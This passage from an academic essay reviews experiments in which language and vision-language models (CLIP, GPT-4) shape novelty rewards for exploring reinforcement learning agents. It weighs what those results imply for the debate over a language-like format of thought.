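$N(\ell_t)$ is the novelty of the current message, $N(\ell_{t-1})$ is that of the previous one, and $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ are adjustable weights. The added term counts only when a message appears for the first time in an episode. In the other method, L-AMIGo, a "teacher" network sets goals for the agent and earns a reward for goals that are difficult but achievable. These goals are messages such as "open the red door" instead of the grid positions used in the earlier AMIGo.

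Messages raised the average score from 0.41 to 0.76 for NovelD and from 0.57 to 0.84 for AMIGo. They helped most in large worlds. In the smallest of three mazes with locked rooms, they raised NovelD's score only from 0.88 to 0.90, but in the largest they raised it from 0.00 to 0.88. A larger maze has many more possible states but about the same number of messages, which fits Westfall's suggestion that language helps by compressing the range of situations an agent has to deal with. Messages were useful only if they were new or challenging. When Mu and colleagues gave a fixed reward for every message, agents kept collecting easy ones, for example by walking into the nearest wall.

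The researchers then replaced each message with an arbitrary identifier, so that "go to the red door" became 1 and "go to the blue door" became 2. L-NovelD did about as well as before. Mu and colleagues conclude that language helps in these tasks mainly by grouping states together. That conclusion is less convincing for L-AMIGo, which scored 0.20 higher with real messages than with identifiers, a difference of about three-quarters of its advantage over AMIGo.

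One explanation is that an agent that can already go to the yellow door learns "go to the red door" more easily because the two messages share most of their words. Of the results from these agents, this is the closest to the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn described. However, it concerns messages in a public language, and the shared words may have been enough without any grammar. Shuffling the words within each message would test whether grammar mattered.

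### Later methods

Gupta, Karkus and colleagues (2022), in *Foundation Models for Semantic Novelty in Reinforcement Learning*, also based a novelty reward on CLIP's embeddings and reported better exploration than the leading methods of the time. Andres and Del Ser (2024) tested this approach in *Fostering Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning with Pretrained Foundation Models* and found mixed results. When the novelty reward took the whole maze into account, CLIP's embeddings let agents solve two large mazes that they could not solve with embeddings learnt during training. But in a task that involved finding a key, agents using CLIP's embeddings needed 5.13 million steps instead of 2.07 million.

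A simple count of repeat visits sometimes mattered more than the choice of embedding. When Andres and Del Ser removed the count, agents with CLIP's embeddings needed 14.92 million steps for one maze, up from 0.58 million. The comparison also can't show what captions contributed, because it included no model pretrained on a large collection of images alone.

A newer method, *SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025), uses a VLM's judgement instead of distances between embeddings. GPT-4 compared pairs of images from a simulated world and chose the more interesting one. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, so the agent benefits from GPT-4's knowledge of what people find interesting. The agent learnt to predict which situations would score highly, went to them, and then tried actions whose results it could not predict. In a simulation of a robot arm at a desk, the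 reward peaked when, for example, the arm opened a drawer. Sancaktar and colleagues report that their agents interacted more with objects during exploration.

### Where the classification result came from

The evidence that such agents also become better at classifying images comes from *Curious Representation Learning for Embodied Intelligence* (Du, Gan and Isola, 2021). Language played no part in it. The agent explored simulated buildings while a separate vision encoder learnt from the images it collected, using SimCLR's method of matching altered versions of the same picture. Before some rescaling, the agent's reward was

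$$r_t = 1 - \text{sim}(z_t^{1}, z_t^{2})$$

where $z_t^{1}$ and $z_t^{2}$ are the encoder's embeddings of two altered versions of the current view. If their similarity was 0.9, the agent earned 0.1, and if it was 0.4, the agent earned 0.6. The agent therefore sought out views that the encoder handled badly, and the encoder improved by training on them. Neither of them received any captions or category names.

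Du and colleagues then fitted a linear classifier to the encoder's embeddings of real photographs from 59 scene categories. The classifier's accuracy was 21.2%, compared with 9.2% using an untrained encoder and 54.6% using one trained on ImageNet. The network that chose the agent's actions had its own vision encoder, which reached only 4.7%, and another network, trained to navigate to set locations, reached 4.3%. This is a problem for Westfall's argument, because the encoders that learnt by acting classified scenes much worse than the one that learnt by matching pictures.

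The researchers introduced language only after training the encoder, when they froze it and used it in agents that followed written directions. In one test in unfamiliar rooms, these agents reached their goal 16.9% of the time, compared with 15.2% for agents trained from scratch. An encoder trained without language therefore helped slightly with a language task, which is the reverse of what Westfall needs to show.

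Tam's and Mu's teams did not test whether their agents classified images better, so the gains in exploration and in classification come from different experiments. Better exploration could still help a classifier by supplying more useful images. When Du and colleagues confined the agent to a single house, the classifier's five best guesses included the right category 11.0% of the time with images collected through curiosity and 9.5% with images from random exploration. Researchers could repeat this comparison with an agent guided by language.

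### From useful categories to mentalese

According to Westfall, language helps because its categories mostly ignore differences that don't matter for action, such as viewing angle, and mark differences that do. He thinks object files suit the same purpose, since a record that a particular thing is a cup indicates what can be done with it, whatever angle it is seen from. A language of thought might have evolved for this reason. He adds that mentalese is probably quite unlike natural languages, and that similar performance can come from different underlying abilities.

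The experiments support the value of abstraction. An agent needs to know which differences matter before it has explored enough to find out, and captions supply distinctions that people have already found useful. An animal without language would need to get such distinctions elsewhere, perhaps from inborn abstract categories. But abstract content is only one of the six properties of a language-like format. L-NovelD did just as well with bare identifiers, and Tam's method needed only distances between vectors, which don't require predicates or logical operators. Attah and Machery object that the evidence in the original article also fits other formats that its authors accept, and the same objection applies to these experiments.

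In Tam's experiments, moreover, the language-shaped embeddings were used to reward the agent for discovering new things, not as part of its own vision. An agent can learn from such rewards without representing what it sees in the same way the embeddings do.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues welcome Westfall's commentary as a complement to their case, though they agree that natural language is not "a simple blueprint for mental syntax". They suggest that features such as predicates and logical connectives may have evolved more than once because they are useful, just as separate groups of fish evolved fins of the same shape. Researchers could look for evidence of this by building the same categories into the vision of two artificial agents, as unstructured labels in one and as symbols that combine in the other, and testing whether the second agent acts more successfully.
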